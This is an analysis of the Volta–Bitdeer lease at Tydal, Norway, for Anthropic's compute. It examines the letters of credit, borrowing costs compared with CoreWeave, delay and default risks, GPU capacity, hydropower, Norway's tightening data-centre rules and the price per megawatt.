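Bitdeer's main protection is about $1.3 billion in letters of credit meant to support Volta's obligations under the lease. Banks would pay Bitdeer if Volta didn't. The letters don't protect the lenders who finance the machines, or Volta itself if Anthropic stops paying.

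In the August release, Bitdeer wrote only that it "anticipated" the letters, subject to customary conditions. It expected affiliates of JPMorgan and an unnamed second large institution to arrange them. Six days later, on its second-quarter results call, Bitdeer (2026) still described the support as anticipated. The highlights of its November results that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced mention the lease but not the letters. It is therefore unclear whether any bank has issued them.

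Bitdeer, the landlord, may terminate the lease if Volta misses certain milestones for putting the credit support in place. The deal was firmer than Lambda's in Texas, which had no lease, but the lease that took effect in August still depended on Volta's banks.

Palmer compared the $1.3 billion with about four and a half years of average rent. A more useful comparison is with the $1.16 billion that falls due in years seven to ten. If the letters stayed at their full size, they would cover the whole gap. But landlords sometimes let tenants reduce such support as they build a record of paying on time, and Bitdeer hasn't published a schedule.

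A bank that pays out on a letter of credit then claims the money back from its customer, in this case Volta. Volta raised $300 million in its August funding round, less than a quarter of the sum the letters would guarantee, so the banks must be relying on something else. The most likely security is Anthropic's payments, perhaps with a guarantee from another investor. If so, the letters move Bitdeer's risk to banks that, like everyone else in the project, depend on Anthropic.

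JPMorgan advised Volta on the lease, its affiliates were to help arrange the letters, and it is leading Volta's effort to raise debt. The bank therefore knows the project well and has a strong interest in completing it. But it may keep little of its own money at risk, because a bank that arranges a large loan usually sells most of it to other lenders.

### Volta's equity and debt

The $300 million Volta raised is roughly one year's average rent at Tydal. Volta's $2.4 billion valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, and most of that isn't money Volta can spend. Nearly all the other money it needs has to come from lenders.

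Volta has two announced or reported sources of debt, each of $5 billion. It announced the first, a financing programme with the Spanish asset manager Azora, on 4 August. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia and Dell back AI cloud startup Volta at a $2.4bn valuation*, describes it as a pool that Azora arranged from a mix of banks. JPMorgan began approaching lenders for the second three weeks later. Stanciuc noted at the time that nobody had explained whether JPMorgan was finding lenders for the Azora programme or raising a separate sum.

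The two $5 billion financings probably overlap. The amounts are the same, the reports came weeks apart, and JPMorgan was bringing in banks, which someone has to do to assemble a pool of bank money. Volta also has little obvious use yet for $10 billion. It has announced no site other than Tydal, where $5 billion is already about $41 million for each of the 121 IT megawatts, ten times what Bitdeer expected in August to spend per megawatt on finishing the building.

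Some evidence points the other way. Volta described the Azora money as already arranged, and as a way to help its customers in general afford chips. If that was accurate, JPMorgan would not have needed to start sounding out lenders at the end of the month. But companies often announce a programme's intended size before lenders have committed to all of it, so it is safer to count $5 billion until one of the companies explains the two figures.

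By mid-October the search had become harder. In *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, published by the news site Semafor, DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) reported that bankers were marketing the Norwegian project's debt that week. DiMauro and Hoffman took the debt's high interest rates and a credit-rating provision as signs of lenders' "skittishness".

A credit-rating provision usually changes the terms of a loan if a rating agency gives the borrower, the customer or the debt itself too low a grade. The lender might then charge more interest or demand more security. This compensates the lender when the loan becomes riskier, but it also makes the borrower pay more just when its business is in trouble.

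DiMauro and Hoffman call Tydal an "Anthropic-backed" project. This most naturally means that lenders are counting on Anthropic's payments for the computing. It doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic has guaranteed Volta's debt. A guarantee would be a much larger promise, because lenders could collect from Anthropic even if Volta never delivered a working machine.

It is unclear whether the loan has closed since October, or on what terms. Seven weeks isn't very long for a company that has never built anything to look for lenders, but time is short. Bitdeer's date for the first halls was eleven weeks away when bankers were marketing the debt. Someone has to pay for the computers before Dell delivers them, unless Dell or Nvidia agrees to be paid later.

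### How expensive neocloud debt became

CoreWeave's loans are the best guide to what lenders charge, because the company borrows often and publishes many of its terms. Its borrowing costs vary widely depending on which customer's contract backs the loan.

In March 2026 CoreWeave arranged an $8.5 billion loan against its contract with a large AI customer. Moody's rated the loan A3, comfortably within the investment-grade range that agencies consider fairly safe. According to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave secures $8.5B for AI cloud expansion*, CoreWeave paid a fixed rate of about 5.9% on one part of the loan and 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight dollar borrowing, on another. The two rates suggest a benchmark of around 3.6%.

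In May CoreWeave borrowed another $3.1 billion against contracts with two customers below investment grade. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave's New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt* reports an interest rate 4.5 percentage points above SOFR, or about 8% in total, after strong demand let CoreWeave cut half a point from its original offer. That premium over SOFR was still about twice what CoreWeave paid on the earlier loan, which was backed by contracts with stronger customers.

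Investors were enthusiastic that spring. In April CoreWeave enlarged a sale of bonds and convertible securities by $1 billion, and the following week it sold another $1 billion of bonds without the usual investor meetings, The Information reported. Between the two sales, CoreWeave announced Anthropic as a customer.

Investors and lenders were more cautious in the autumn. By November, CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded around 15%, according to Patience. At the end of that month, CoreWeave was offering lenders 3.25 points over a benchmark on a $4.3 billion loan tied to its contract with Meta, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. That is one point more than in March, though both loans depend on a large customer. The comparison is rough because the loans may differ in length and security, and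 the price could still change before the sale.

Lenders were still lending to some neoclouds. The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers* describes a new loan to Nscale on top of two earlier in the year. But Nscale had raised $2 billion of equity in March at a valuation of $14.6 billion. Shareholders lose their money before lenders do, so Nscale's lenders have much more equity protecting them than Volta's do.

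Volta probably has to pay more for financing than CoreWeave did in May. Anthropic has a lot of cash but made an operating loss in the third quarter, and Volta has not yet finished a project. Nvidia can't easily fill the gap because it now expects neoclouds to find their own financing first. Anthropic has warned its shareholders that suppliers might fail to get affordable financing, a risk that applies particularly to Volta.

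### What Anthropic's payments have to cover

On the reported terms, Anthropic pays Volta an average of $1.67 billion a year. Level rent is $294 million a year, which leaves about $1.37 billion a year, or $8.2 billion over the six years, for everything else.

The amount that remains depends heavily on the interest rate. The table assumes that Volta borrows $5 billion for Tydal and repays it in six equal yearly instalments, so it owes nothing when Anthropic's contract ends.

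| Interest rate | Comparable borrowing | Yearly payment to lenders | Left each year after lenders and rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | CoreWeave's loan tied to Meta, November | $1,049 million | $324 million |
| 8% | CoreWeave's loan tied to weaker customers, May | $1,082 million | $291 million |
| 12% | None; a middle case | $1,216 million | $157 million |
| 15% | CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, November | $1,321 million | $52 million |

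Volta has to pay for electricity out of the amount in the last column, unless Anthropic pays for it separately. A site that draws 133 megawatts all year uses about 1.17 million megawatt-hours, so each $10 increase in the price per megawatt-hour costs Volta about $12 million a year. At an assumed price of $50, the annual bill would be $58 million. Volta would then lose money at an interest rate of 15%, even before paying any engineers, but would make a reasonable profit at 8%.

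Volta's lenders will have security over the machines or the Anthropic contract, so 15% is an extreme case. The "high interest rates" in the Semafor report still matter a lot, because the table shows that an increase from 8% to 12% would cost Volta $134 million a year, nearly half of what it would have left at 8%.

The results also depend on how much Volta borrows and on whether the whole $10 billion is for Tydal. Andreessen Horowitz linked the full sum to the 133-megawatt site, but if some of it pays for capacity elsewhere, Tydal has less income to cover the same rent.

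Volta could lower its yearly payments by deferring part of the debt. If it still owed $1 billion after six years, its payments at 8% interest would fall by about $136 million a year. But it would then owe that $1 billion on old machines when its only known customer was free to leave.

Lenders have accepted a similar mismatch before. CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan of August 2026 runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). But CoreWeave has many customers and some experience of finding new ones for its machines. Volta would be asking lenders to trust that it could find new customers in 2033, having never done so before.

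Stanciuc expected lenders to ask about the sixteen-year lease first. They should ask, since a landlord who isn't getting rent could shut the hall with the lenders' machines inside. But if Volta repays them within six years, the rent for years seven to ten is mostly a risk for others, and the lenders have more reason to worry about whether the machines start on time.

### If the capacity arrives late

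Who pays for a delay at Tydal depends first on who caused it.

If Bitdeer finishes a hall late, it normally can't charge rent until the hall is finished. A three-month delay to the first two halls would cost it about $29 million of rent at the first-year rate. Volta could lose more, because it may already be paying interest on machines it has nowhere to install. The lease may require Bitdeer to compensate Volta, or let Volta leave after a long delay, but neither company has published such terms.

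Bitdeer also has to raise money. In August it still needed to spend about $500 million at Tydal, and it planned to borrow well over that amount so it could fund other projects too. Its gross profit for the third quarter was $10.8 million, Ward reports. On the August call, Bitdeer's chief strategy officer, Haris Basit, said the anticipated letters of credit would help the company borrow on attractive terms. A delay to Volta's letters could therefore make it harder for Bitdeer to finish the building Volta is waiting for.

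A delay on Volta's side would cost Volta much more. If the halls were ready but the computers arrived three months late, rent for the whole site would come to about $58 million, and interest on $5 billion at 8% would add $100 million. Two such quarters would cost more than the $300 million funding round. Volta can reduce the interest by drawing the loan in stages as machines arrive, as CoreWeave does with several of its loans, but this wouldn't reduce the rent.

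Anthropic probably pays nothing for machines it hasn't received, though it might have paid a deposit. If delivery were late, it would lose the use of the capacity. Three months of Tydal's capacity is worth about $417 million at the contract price. If short-term compute costs 50% more, a rough estimate based on Anthropic's third-quarter results, replacing that capacity would cost an extra $200 million or so, provided that another supplier had the machines. Anthropic's contract may include compensation for delay and a date after which it can cancel. A cancellation date would worry Volta's lenders most, because Volta could then lose its six-year customer over a late delivery.

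### If Volta defaults

A default would hurt Volta's shareholders first. They could lose their whole investment, but normally nothing more. Nvidia and Michael Dell, the founder of Dell Technologies, might already have recovered part of their loss through equipment sales.

Bitdeer's position depends on the letters of credit. Its tenant is a Volta subsidiary, so Bitdeer can't demand the rent from the rest of Volta unless the parent company guaranteed the lease. With the letters in place, Bitdeer could claim up to $1.3 billion from the banks for what Volta owed, more than twice what Bitdeer still had left to spend on the site as of August. It also keeps full ownership of the campus and could look for another tenant.

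Without the letters, Bitdeer would depend on finding that tenant quickly. Palmer expected the lease to bring in about $264 million a year after the costs of running the property, so two years of that income would repay the remaining building work. Bitdeer could probably re-let the powered halls if they were as scarce as in 2026. Re-letting them would be much harder if Volta had failed because demand for compute had collapsed.

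If Volta failed, its lenders would most likely take control of the machines, and their chances of being repaid would depend on whether Anthropic was still paying. If Volta had failed because it borrowed too expensively or managed the site badly, the lenders would want to keep the computers running, since Anthropic's payments would be worth more than a sale of used hardware. Bitdeer would want the same because it would get its rent. Lenders, landlords and customers often agree in advance that a new operator may take over in such a case, and Anthropic might then notice little change beyond the operator's name. No such agreement is public for Tydal.

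The lenders would be worse off if Anthropic itself stopped paying. They would have to rent out or sell the machines, probably when other AI companies were cutting back too. Broadcom took on much of this risk in Anthropic's TPU-leasing vehicle, but nobody is known to have done the same for the Nvidia machines at Tydal. This may be one reason for the high interest rates.

Anthropic mainly risks an interruption to its computing supply. It could also lose any money it had paid in advance, because lenders are usually repaid before a customer without collateral. Losing 121 megawatts would be awkward but manageable for a company with several far larger suppliers.

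### If Anthropic leaves after six years

Anthropic can leave Tydal when its contract ends, probably in 2033, without owing anything for the remaining years of the lease. Volta then has to pay about $1.16 billion in rent over four years. To save this from Anthropic's payments, Volta would have to set aside almost $200 million a year from the start. That would take about two-thirds of what it had left after paying its lenders and landlord if the interest rate were 8%, and more than it had left if the rate were 12%.

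However, Volta could keep the site running after Anthropic's contract ends even if the next customer paid much less. If Volta has repaid its lenders by then, its main costs will be rent and electricity, which together come to about $350 million a year at $50 per megawatt-hour. Anthropic's reported annual price is almost five times that total.

Whether the old machines can earn even that much depends on how fast the price of computing falls. Suppose Anthropic's fixed price is fair on average over its six years. If market prices fall by 20% a year, the machines could earn about $2.1 billion in years seven to ten, against $1.4 billion for rent and electricity, though by the tenth year they would barely break even. If prices fall by 30% a year, the machines would earn only about $1.0 billion over the same period, and from the eighth year their income wouldn't cover even the rent. Staff and repair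 costs would make both results worse.

Volta could also replace the machines, because its lease covers halls and power, not Vera Rubin systems. Newer chips would earn much more from the same 121 megawatts, but Volta would have to raise billions again and probably sign a customer first. By then it would at least have six years of operating experience to show lenders, which it didn't have in 2026.

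The lease could become Volta's most valuable asset. Its rent rises by only 3% a year, and Volta alone decides whether to stay after year ten. If powered sites are still scarce in the 2030s, Volta can keep the halls at the agreed rent or use the eight-year extension, so Bitdeer would gain little from the strong market. If sites are plentiful, Volta can leave, and Bitdeer would lose a tenant that would have paid about $2 billion over the remaining six years.

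Before year ten, the letters of credit protect Bitdeer against a deliberate default. If the halls were losing money in year seven and the parent company hadn't guaranteed the lease, Volta might find it cheaper to let its Norwegian subsidiary go bankrupt than to pay four more years of rent. Bitdeer could then claim the rent from the banks, if the letters existed and the amount they covered hadn't fallen.

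Anthropic has the easiest choice of anyone in the project, because it can leave or offer to stay at a lower price, knowing that Volta has to pay the rent either way. It would have less bargaining power if compute were still scarce and other customers wanted the site. The contract may give Anthropic a right to extend at an agreed price, or require it to announce its decision well in advance. A year's notice would give Volta time to find another customer, but a few weeks' notice could leave 121 megawatts of machines idle while Volta still owes rent.

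## What the Norwegian site adds to Anthropic's other capacity

Tydal would give Anthropic new Nvidia machines early in 2027 and a large European site that it doesn't rent from a hyperscaler. Both are scarce in the rest of its portfolio. The chips and the work they can do are much the same as at its other Nvidia sites, and the price per megawatt is probably a little lower.

A site counts as a complement here if it does something better than the rest of Anthropic's capacity. Ordinary capacity can still be worth renting, especially since Anthropic has been rationing customers' usage. But Anthropic could replace ordinary capacity with any cheaper alternative, whereas if it lost a complement, its remaining capacity would do that site's job less well.

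### Vera Rubin and the number of chips

A Vera Rubin system is a rack, a tall cabinet of processors that work together as one machine. It has 72 Rubin GPUs, which do most of the calculation, and 36 Vera CPUs, which prepare the data and manage the work. The design has six types of chip, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*. The other four move data between the GPUs, between racks, and in and out of the system.

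When Nvidia launched the Vera Rubin platform in January 2026, it claimed that the platform could cut the cost of generating a token by up to a factor of ten compared with Blackwell, the previous generation, and train some models with a quarter as many GPUs. Both figures are the vendor's best cases and apply to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The gains on other work are likely to be smaller.

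The new racks also use more electricity. Analysts have put a Vera Rubin rack at roughly 190 to 230 kilowatts, depending on how hard the operator runs it, against 120 to 140 for a Blackwell rack. That is enough for a rough estimate of how many GPUs fit into Volta's 121 IT megawatts:

1. Storage, ordinary servers and the wider network might take 5% to 15% of the power, leaving 103 to 115 megawatts for the racks.
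2. At 190 to 230 kilowatts each, that supports about 450 to 600 racks.
3. With 72 GPUs in each rack, the halls could hold about 32,000 to 44,000 GPUs.

The middle of that range is 38,000 GPUs, which would make Anthropic's reported price about $5 per GPU per hour. Each Rubin GPU contains two large pieces of silicon that Nvidia used to count separately, so a count twice as high could describe the same machines.

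Nscale's data centre at Narvik, in northern Norway, allows a rough check on how many chips Tydal could run. Its first stage is 230 megawatts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Launches Stargate in Europe With Norwegian Deal* (2025), and Sacra's *Stargate Norway gives Nscale credibility* puts the target at 100,000 Nvidia chips. If the two figures belong together, each chip needs 2.3 kilowatts, and Tydal's 133 gross megawatts would run about 58,000 of them. Narvik's chips are from an earlier generation that draws less power, so a number below 58,000 makes sense for Tydal.

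The machines probably cost Volta between $4 billion and $5 billion. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to planning documents, the chips for Nscale's West Virginia campus would cost $47 billion for about 1.35 gigawatts. At the same cost per megawatt, the chips at Tydal would cost $4.2 billion, close to the $5 billion Volta has been trying to borrow.

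In *Hvis du er et elektron, er Tydal veldig sentralt*, Haakon Bryhni, the chairman of Tydal Data Center, gave Viseth (2026) a far higher investment figure of 500 billion kroner, or about $52 billion. That is more than the cost of the chips for a campus eleven times as large. His figure was probably ten times too high, since $5 billion is about 48 billion kroner.

Tydal adds no new type of hardware. Nscale and Lambda are also to supply Vera Rubin systems, and the deal that Microsoft and Anthropic announced in November 2025 covered these systems too.

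### A head start in 2027

Tydal's main advantage is that it should be ready before Nscale's site. On 20 November, Viseth reported that operations were due to start at New Year. Nscale's Vera Rubin capacity won't begin to arrive until late 2027, and Anthropic could lose its SpaceX machines well before then.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around New Year 2027 | First Tydal halls ready for Volta's computers, about 60 IT megawatts |
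| January 2027 | Either side may give notice on the first SpaceX agreement |
| First quarter of 2027 | Remaining Volta halls ready, about 60 IT megawatts |
| March 2027 | Either side may give notice on the second SpaceX agreement |
| Early April 2027 | Earliest end of the first SpaceX agreement |
| End of May 2027 | Earliest end of the second SpaceX agreement |
| Late 2027 | First Nscale capacity in West Virginia |

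Anthropic has told investors that Anthropic Direct will let it "backfill the short-term compute we procure during periods of high demand". Cape Fear Advisors assume that Anthropic would give up SpaceX's machines first. Volta's contract isn't part of Anthropic Direct, but the Norwegian machines could serve the same purpose.

The Norwegian machines wouldn't replace much of Anthropic's short-term compute. At the reported price, three months at Tydal cost about 8% of what Anthropic spent on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. Short-term compute costs more for the same capacity, and if that premium is about 50%, the Norwegian machines could replace about an eighth of it. SpaceX's bill at full delivery is nearly twice Anthropic's third-quarter short-term spending, and against that bill the share falls to about 7%.

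Tydal looks more substantial when the sites are compared by electricity. Colossus 1, SpaceX's older site in Memphis, draws about two and a half times as much power as Tydal's computers will, but Tydal's Vera Rubin chips are two generations newer than many of the chips in Memphis. If Vera Rubin does two and a half times as much work per megawatt, which is plausible for at least some jobs, Tydal could match all of Colossus 1. It would still fall far short of everything Anthropic rents from SpaceX, because the contract also covers the newer Colossus II.

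If SpaceX took its machines back in the spring, Tydal would replace only part of the lost capacity. Allowing for installation, Anthropic might have only the first half of the Norwegian capacity by early April.

Tydal's timing complements Anthropic's other capacity only until late 2027. Once Nscale's first building opens, Anthropic will have nearly four times as many megawatts of the same machines there. A delay of two or three quarters at Tydal would erase most of its head start. Microsoft could also shorten that head start by delivering Vera Rubin systems early in 2027, but neither company has published a schedule for them.

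### Hydropower, cooling and waste heat

The village of Tydal is remote but close to a lot of hydropower. As Bryhni says in the remark that gives Viseth's article its title, "If you're an electron, Tydal is very central." Stanciuc describes a campus with local hydropower and two grid connections, so it can keep running if one connection fails.

Cheap electricity matters little to Anthropic. In 2024 and 2025, wholesale prices in the central Norwegian price area, which includes Tydal, averaged well below $50 per megawatt-hour before grid charges and tax. Even at $50, power for Volta's halls would cost only about 3.5% of what Anthropic is reported to pay. Halving that price would save $29 million a year, which would matter more to Volta because its margin is thin.

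Efficient cooling is worth much more, because it leaves more of a fixed power supply for the computers. Tydal aims to keep cooling and losses to about 10% of the computers' own consumption, at which 133 gross megawatts would support 121 IT megawatts. At 30%, the same supply would support only 102. The 19-megawatt difference would be worth about $260 million a year at the contract price.

Norway's cold climate only partly explains the site's efficiency. Google reports similar efficiency across its data centres in much warmer places, and Nvidia designed Vera Rubin to work with cooling water as warm as 45°C. In most climates, outside air can cool water to that temperature without refrigeration.

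Bitdeer is also installing what Viseth calls the largest battery in the Nordic countries, able to supply the site's full 180 megawatts. When the grid is under strain, the site switches to its battery or cuts its consumption, an idea Bryhni calls a "breathing data centre". If the battery ran out during a long cold spell, Volta might have to slow Anthropic's machines, and it isn't public whether the contract allows that.

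The landlord has built a road, heating pipes, fibre and power lines to a nearby municipal plot, where Bryhni hopes to see greenhouses or fish farming. Bitdeer (2026) mentioned food production as a use for the data centre's heat when it hired its builder in March. Norway doesn't require data centres to reuse their heat, and Viseth names no business that has agreed to take it. Reusing the heat could improve Bitdeer's standing in the municipality, but it doesn't add to Anthropic's compute.

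Tydal relies on hydropower, whereas some of Anthropic's planned American sites are to burn natural gas. Generating the electricity for Volta's halls from gas would emit roughly half a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Using hydropower saves less than that in total emissions, because the hydropower used in Tydal can't replace fossil fuel elsewhere.

### Norway becomes more restrictive

Norwegian policy changed quickly while Bitdeer was building. In July 2026 the digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, still rejected calls to require licences for data centres. She argued that energy policy was the right tool and that licensing might breach Norway's single-market agreement with the European Union, according to Digi.no's *Flere partier krever konsesjonskrav for datasentre* (2026).

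By 9 November the government had changed its mind and announced that it aimed to introduce licensing, in *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2026). On the same day Statnett, which runs the national grid, stopped reserving capacity for new data centres until 1 August 2027 at the latest. It also stopped processing new applications for the technical approval that facilities need, as Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026) reports.

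The pause threatened the Volta deal for a few hours. Viseth writes that it could have put Tydal in breach of contract, at great cost, but that it then became clear the site could start as planned. Sævold (2026) found in *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen* that only six of 24 grid reservations with connection dates before 1 August escaped the pause. Tydal is presumably one of the six. Viseth doesn't distinguish between Tydal's phases, but Bitdeer listed the power supply for all of them as online in July.

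Five parties with 140 of the 169 seats in parliament reached a compromise on 3 December. They want the government to study a licensing scheme, a fee for reserving grid capacity and ways for data centres to contribute to new power generation (Sævold, 2026, *Fra hasteforslag om datasenterstans til forlik*). They also want it to implement a ban on cryptocurrency mining. The compromise does not halt construction, although two of the five parties had earlier demanded a halt.

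Facilities that already have technical approval may still connect in the meantime, and parliament has provisionally scheduled the matter for 11 December (Teige, 2026, *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans*). The majority also wants stricter connection rules before Statnett lifts its pause (Tveitdal, 2026, *Flertall for strengere regulering av datasentre*).

The mining ban should not hurt Tydal, which had removed its bitcoin machines by the summer. Bryhni expects the site to meet many of the likely licensing conditions because it followed Statnett's newest technical requirements. He has an interest in saying so, but the battery makes his claim believable.

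A harsher outcome is possible. Nejad (2026) reports in *Åpner for inngrep i eksisterende datasentre* that Lars Haltbrekken, a member of parliament for the Socialist Left Party, is open to intervening in existing data centres and wants all new ones to wait for the licensing scheme. His party is not one of the five parties, so his view is unlikely to become law soon. A charge for new power generation is more likely, and it would reduce Volta's margin unless Volta can pass it on.

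Politicians in Tydal itself are pleased. Stammler Jaliff relays a Swedish television report that the municipality sees only advantages and expects more than 100 permanent jobs. Jens Arne Kvello, a local Centre Party politician, said that a rural municipality normally has to subsidise new businesses, but here it was the other way round. His party is one of the two that had wanted a national halt. Some residents may dislike the project, but neither this report nor Viseth's interview mentions any who do.

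The sharper objection is that Norway gives its hydropower to foreign technology giants without requiring any of the resulting computing to stay in the country. Two Conservative politicians made this complaint in a Digi.no opinion piece, *Vi må stille krav til datasentre* (2026). One of them, Aleksander Stokkebø, later led the December negotiations.

In the summer, Bryhni gave a million GPU-hours to two Norwegian research institutions from the quarter of the site that Volta isn't leasing, and he plans to give away another million. The machines that Anthropic would rent could supply a million GPU-hours in about 26 hours.

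The new restrictions make Anthropic's existing contract more valuable and harder to repeat. A company that wants another 121 megawatts in Norway will probably have to wait until at least August 2027 for a reservation, and then may need a licence. Reynir Johannesson, head of the Norwegian data-centre association, warned in Digi.no's *Dobbel datasenterbrems vekker reaksjoner* (2026) that developers would build in other countries if the measures turned out badly. Anthropic can easily do that, since most of its known capacity is in the United States.

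### European customers and the location of data

The best evidence that Anthropic will serve Europe from Tydal comes from its landlord. According to Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026), Bryhni said in August that the American customer, which he was not allowed to name, would supply AI services to Europe and have many customers in Norway. He also said that Tydal had leased dark fibre in many directions, meaning unused optical cable that the tenant lights up with its own equipment.

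The next day Fossen (2026), in *Anthropic er trolig kunden i Tydal*, reported that Anthropic was probably the customer that would serve Europe from the site. His article probably draws on the same interview, so it adds little support for the claim about Europe. Bryhni may well know his tenant's plans, but he doesn't decide which jobs Anthropic runs, and he had good reason to stress the benefits to Norway.

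Being closer to users isn't much of an argument for Tydal, since it saves only about 80 milliseconds per round trip to Frankfurt. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and Frankfurt is about 1,450 kilometres from Tydal and 6,900 from Nscale's part of West Virginia. If cable routes are 50% longer than the straight-line distances, a round trip takes about 22 milliseconds from Tydal and 103 from West Virginia.

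Saving 80 milliseconds helps in a spoken conversation, but most written answers from Claude take seconds. Even a programming job that makes 200 requests one after another would finish only 16 seconds sooner.

Europe's mornings fall during the American night, when servers in the United States have the most spare capacity. Anthropic could therefore use those servers to meet much of its European demand, as long as its customers accept being served from the United States.

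For some customers, the site's location matters mainly because of where their data is held. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, also applies in Norway, so companies can move personal data freely between Norway and EU countries. Transfers to the United States are also legal, but they need safeguards such as standard contract terms. Banks, hospitals and public bodies may prefer, or have to promise, to keep their data in Europe.

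Customers can already use Claude in the European regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds. Tydal could add European capacity for customers who buy directly from Anthropic. In February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic began offering direct customers US-only processing for a 10% surcharge. It needs machines in Europe to make a similar offer there.

Such an offer could be worth more than cheap hydropower. Tydal's capacity might support about $2.9 billion of yearly revenue. A 10% surcharge on all of it would bring in $290 million a year, five times the cost of the electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour, but only some customers would pay the surcharge.

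The Norwegian site would not satisfy a government that wants computing under purely European control. American authorities can order an American company to hand over data it controls, wherever it keeps that data. A Singapore company owns the landlord, and Volta has offices in London, Palo Alto and New York.

Tydal's location makes it a modest complement to Anthropic's other capacity. It gives Anthropic a European site outside Amazon's and Google's control, in a country with abundant clean power. How useful this is depends on whether Anthropic sells European processing directly, and the reported terms don't show that it will.

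### Training, serving customers or both

About 38,000 Vera Rubin GPUs are enough for serious training. If Nvidia's best-case claim held, they could train a suitable model as fast as about 150,000 Blackwell GPUs. Viseth notes that Olivia, the machine Norwegian researchers use for AI, has 448 Nvidia GPUs.

The Tydal site is small by Anthropic's standards. 22V Research assumes that Anthropic has an average of 2 gigawatts of IT capacity in 2026 and models a future with 7. Tydal would be 6% of the 2026 capacity and less than 2% of the future capacity. The largest pretraining runs work best on one very large group of connected chips, and spreading a run over distant sites slows it down, so Anthropic would more likely use Tydal for medium-sized models, experiments or later stages of training.

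Serving customers suits the site at least as well. In 22V Research's example, machines are busy 60% of the time and tokens sell for $1.75 per million. On those assumptions, 121 megawatts used only to serve customers would produce about 8.5 trillion tokens a day and $5.4 billion of revenue a year, more than three times what Anthropic reportedly pays Volta. At $1.00 per million, a price 22V Research also considers, the same output would earn $3.1 billion a year. However, newer chips such as Vera Rubin should produce more tokens per megawatt than the 2026 average.

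The site's design would allow both training models and serving customers. Bitdeer is fitting a bank of high-voltage capacitors to even out swings in the GPUs' power use, which are worst in training, when thousands of chips pause to exchange results and then restart together. Bryhni's remark about services for Europe points towards serving customers.

Anthropic will most likely split Tydal between customers' requests, which would take most of the machines during the European day, and research, which would take more of them at night. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results, would fit easily into the quiet hours because most of its work is generating text. Anthropic can split any large Nvidia site this way, so in this respect Tydal only adds more of the same kind of capacity.

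### The price per megawatt

Volta looks about 15% cheaper per megawatt than Nscale, based on reported totals of $10 billion for Volta and $45 billion for Nscale, but the two prices may not cover the same things.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the whole $10 billion is for Tydal. Channel Insider describes the deal as a Norwegian data-centre contract, but according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer's $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease*, which summarises Bloomberg's report, only "part of the service" is to come from there. Nscale's 460 megawatts could be IT power or gross power. The table shows how much these and other uncertainties could change the comparison.

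| Assumption | Volta, per megawatt-year | Nscale, per megawatt-year |
|---|---|---|
| Reported totals, both for IT megawatts | $13.8 million | $16.3 million |
| Nscale's figure is gross; both per gross megawatt | $12.5 million | $16.3 million |
| Nscale's figure is gross, with 20% for cooling and losses; both per IT megawatt | $13.8 million | $19.6 million |
| Only 80% of Volta's $10 billion is for Tydal | $11.0 million | $16.3 million |
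| Anthropic pays for Tydal's electricity separately, at $50 per megawatt-hour | $14.3 million | $16.3 million |

Volta is cheaper in every row. The fourth row is hard to believe if Volta borrows $5 billion for Tydal alone. At 8% interest, its rent and loan payments would be about $1,376 million a year, more than the $1,333 million it would receive from 80% of Anthropic's payments. Either nearly all of Anthropic's payments are for Tydal, or the loan is also meant to pay for machines at other sites.

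The contracts may also divide the running costs differently. w.media describes Volta's lease from Bitdeer as a "modified gross lease", in which the landlord covers some of the building's running costs and the tenant covers the rest. Nobody outside the deal knows which of its costs Volta passes on to Anthropic.

Higher building costs don't obviously explain the gap. Excluding chips, Nscale's campus and its power plant are expected to cost about $24 billion, or $18 million per megawatt. Recovering that over 15 years at 10% interest would take about $2.3 million per megawatt a year, almost the same as the rent Volta pays for each IT megawatt in Norway.

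The earlier capacity was cheaper, which is odd because Anthropic was so short of machines. Volta may have accepted less because it needed a famous first customer to borrow at all. Anthropic may also have wanted a discount for relying on a company that had never delivered anything.

Anthropic would pay about $306 million a year more for Tydal's 121 megawatts at Nscale's price. That difference is 0.4% of what Anthropic owes its suppliers in the 12 months to September 2027, so the price makes Tydal a slightly cheaper substitute for its other capacity rather than a complement to it. If Volta delivered four and a half months late and Anthropic had to rent replacements at a 50% premium, the extra expense would cancel a year's saving.
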